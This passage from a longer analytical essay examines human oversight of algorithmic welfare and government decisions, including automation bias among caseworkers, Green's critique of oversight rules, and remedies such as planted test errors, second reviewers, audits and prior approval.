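A Dutch city uses a program called Avola to help caseworkers determine who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules, and the caseworker makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement with eight people, none of them caseworkers: four from the city's staff, two from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations.

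One participant, a legal adviser at a civil society organisation, pointed out that the city stressed the caseworker's final say in its public register of algorithms, but that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be under time pressure. If they disagreed with Avola, they might have to write a report, and quality assurance staff would check whether the deviation was justified. The adviser was describing what could happen, and the researchers did not measure how often caseworkers held back from disagreeing. But the job centres in Poland had a similar arrangement, and their staff hardly ever disagreed with the system.

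If reporting a disagreement with the program takes 20 minutes in an office that allows ten minutes per file, each disagreement uses the time meant for two other applicants. A caseworker may therefore accept the program's output even without trusting it.

Avola's written rules can add to the problem. de Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a population register has outdated information about an applicant. The caseworker may assume the program simply applies the law and not check its data for errors. A wrong refusal then goes out, much as in Maria's case. The applicant can complain, but the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the file.

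De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability, or having to justify one's decisions to others, reduced automation bias. In Poland, however, fear of supervisors discouraged officials from changing the system's recommendations. The difference probably lies in which decisions people had to defend. Officials who may have to defend any decision have a reason to think about all of them, while those who have to defend only disagreements with the system have a reason to agree with it. An office could correct this imbalance by asking for a one-line reason in every case, or by having its quality staff examine as many accepted recommendations as changed ones. Neither would cost much, though both need testing.

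Targets can have the same effect as a duty to justify. The EDPS notes that Australian employees passed many Robodebt notices without proper review, partly because management's targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, among them the GDPR and Canada's directive. Some restrict decisions made solely by software. Others require that officials be free to depart from its advice, or that human input be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they cannot do. People discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones, so when they intervene, they often make the decision worse. Police in London judged a live facial recognition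 system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges disagreed with algorithms, they frequently detained defendants whom the program had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

His other objection is that the rules' promise of human oversight reassures the public and the courts, so an agency can adopt a program that it could not otherwise defend. If officials must constantly override a program because it is inaccurate, or if it leaves out something that the decision requires, the agency should improve it or stop using it, but adding a person lets the agency avoid that choice.

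Oversight rules also shift blame from those who choose a system to those who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks that those who chose such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who used it. He finds a milder case in Austria, where AMS praised its jobseeker model for precision but called it a mere second opinion when criticised.

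Green's argument is strongest against agencies that buy a poor system and rely on staff to correct its results, but it is less conclusive about oversight in general. He acknowledges that the Allegheny staff overrode many errors. Weak oversight may also be better than none, since in the example of 10,000 recommendations, removing the officials would leave 500 errors instead of 440. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems rests on examples of officials and courts using oversight as a justification. Showing that the rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems would require comparing agencies that have such rules with similar ones that do not.

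He does not want to leave everything to the machine either. He accepts that better design could improve human oversight, but doubts that oversight could be fully reliable, because checking a prediction can be harder than making one. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983, when she observed that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work.

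Even perfect oversight would not answer Green's objection that some systems, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, may be unjust however accurate they are, and that good oversight would make them harder to oppose. This objection supports banning certain uses, but it has little bearing on a program that calculates sickness benefit.

### Judging first, with enough time

An office can ask officials to record their own view before it shows them the recommendation. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved decisions. In one of them, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance, but participants liked these designs least. The EDPS mentions that some radiology departments encourage doctors to make an initial judgment before they see the software's.

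The evidence for judging first is better than for most remedies, but it comes mainly from experiments outside public offices. Software also saves little time if an official must first assess the whole file unaided. A benefits office could therefore use judging first only for claims it intends to refuse. The method does not help when the program has already selected the wrong facts, as in Maria's case.

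Officials need time and authority to disagree with the machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and evidence from the Polish job centres suggests that formal authority has little effect when managers discourage officials from using it. These findings support giving officials more time but do not show how much is enough. A convincing test would give randomly chosen teams twice as long per file and compare the number of errors they caught with the number caught by the other teams.

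The EDPS adopts a list of conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The list resembles Ragone's four tests of a human decision but adds a condition about the official's aims, termed "fitting intentions". The Joint Research Centre's results are a good reason to include this condition, since its participants could have rejected the unfair recommendations but had other priorities.

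Training reduces automation bias somewhat. According to the EDPS, people who experience a system's failures during training show less of it afterwards. Green agrees that training can help, but cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Practice with real mistakes is probably more useful than a lecture on the dangers of over-reliance.

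Warnings about uncertain predictions have worked less well. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to interpret information about uncertainty and sometimes made worse decisions because of it.

### Planted errors and second reviewers

Airport security software tests screeners' attention by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable intervals. It tells the screeners immediately whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a model for overseeing automated decisions, because people who rarely see errors gradually stop looking for them.

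Planting errors would also let an office estimate the share of mistakes its officials catch, which it cannot learn from override rates. Suppose an office mixes 40 invented files with known mistakes into a month's work, and its officials catch 12, or 30 per cent. If 500 of the office's 10,000 real recommendations are wrong and officials are equally good at spotting those, they correct 150 and miss 350. Forty files give only a rough estimate, but it is much more informative than knowing that staff changed 0.6 per cent of recommendations.

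The method requires invented mistakes that resemble real ones, and the people who design them will miss some kinds. A file with a misplaced decimal point tests something different from a file with parental leave in the wrong register. The office must also make sure that no invented case leads to a real payment or letter. The technique comes from airports, and its value in a benefits office is still a reasonable guess.

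A second reviewer is a more familiar safeguard. If two people each catch 30 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 51 per cent, or 255 of 500 errors, because both miss only 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). This works only if the second person does not know what the first decided. The EDPS describes this version and another in which the second person confirms or challenges the first one's decision. In that version, the gain may be much smaller, because an official who sees a colleague's approval beside the program's recommendation has two reasons to agree. Both versions also double the hours, so if the office hires nobody, each reviewer has half as long for each case.

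### Audits and approval in advance

Besides planting errors to test its staff, an office can audit real cases to test the results. If an auditor thoroughly checked 400 of the 10,000 decisions, chosen at random, and found 20 errors, the error rate would be about 5 per cent, probably between 3 and 7. Together with the override rate, this figure would show whether officials are changing far too few decisions. About 480 other people would also have wrong decisions, and the audit would help them only if the office traced the cause and reopened their cases. The EDPS warns of this weakness, and recommends sampling across different groups and checking risky cases more often.

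*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that authorities should assess the effectiveness of human control continuously and rigorously, because untested oversight may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off. Audits can reveal that officials are not attentive, as the Polish figures did, although they do not make officials more attentive.

Green would place the main safeguard before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why software belongs in the decision at all, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve the justification. Green asks how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the program is. A reliable program may make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the program is unreliable, people should decide without it. In intermediate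 cases, the agency should leave decisions to people unless it can show that the program improves them.

That evidence would come from experiments. The agency would first observe laypeople using the program, which is quick and cheap, and use the results to improve the design. It would then test the program with the staff who will use it, and adopt it only if they could do the checking expected of them. Afterwards it would keep recording when officials override the program and whether they do so more often for some groups than for others. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of the approval step. Since 2018, city departments there have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it.

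Green proposed that agencies test how well people and the algorithm work together before they use a system. None of the 41 policies he examined required this, so in 2022 the proposal had no track record. It is still the most sensible of the remedies, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. If caseworkers miss most errors, it is also better to learn this before a program has decided 10,000 cases.

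Approval will achieve little, however, if agencies can obtain it by filling in a form. The Dutch city had completed a fundamental rights assessment for Avola. When asked which measures of error it used, the city answered that errors happen, but that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". de Troya and colleagues attribute the lack of detail to limited expertise or resources, and note that the supplier may have tested the program more rigorously than the form shows. But readers of the form could not tell how many errors reached the caseworkers or how many the caseworkers caught.

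Courts could give agencies a reason to measure how often officials correct the machine. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American judges defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The proposal concerns the tools, but the audit could also cover the officials who use them. For example, an agency could plant errors among its files and tell the judge how many its officials found.
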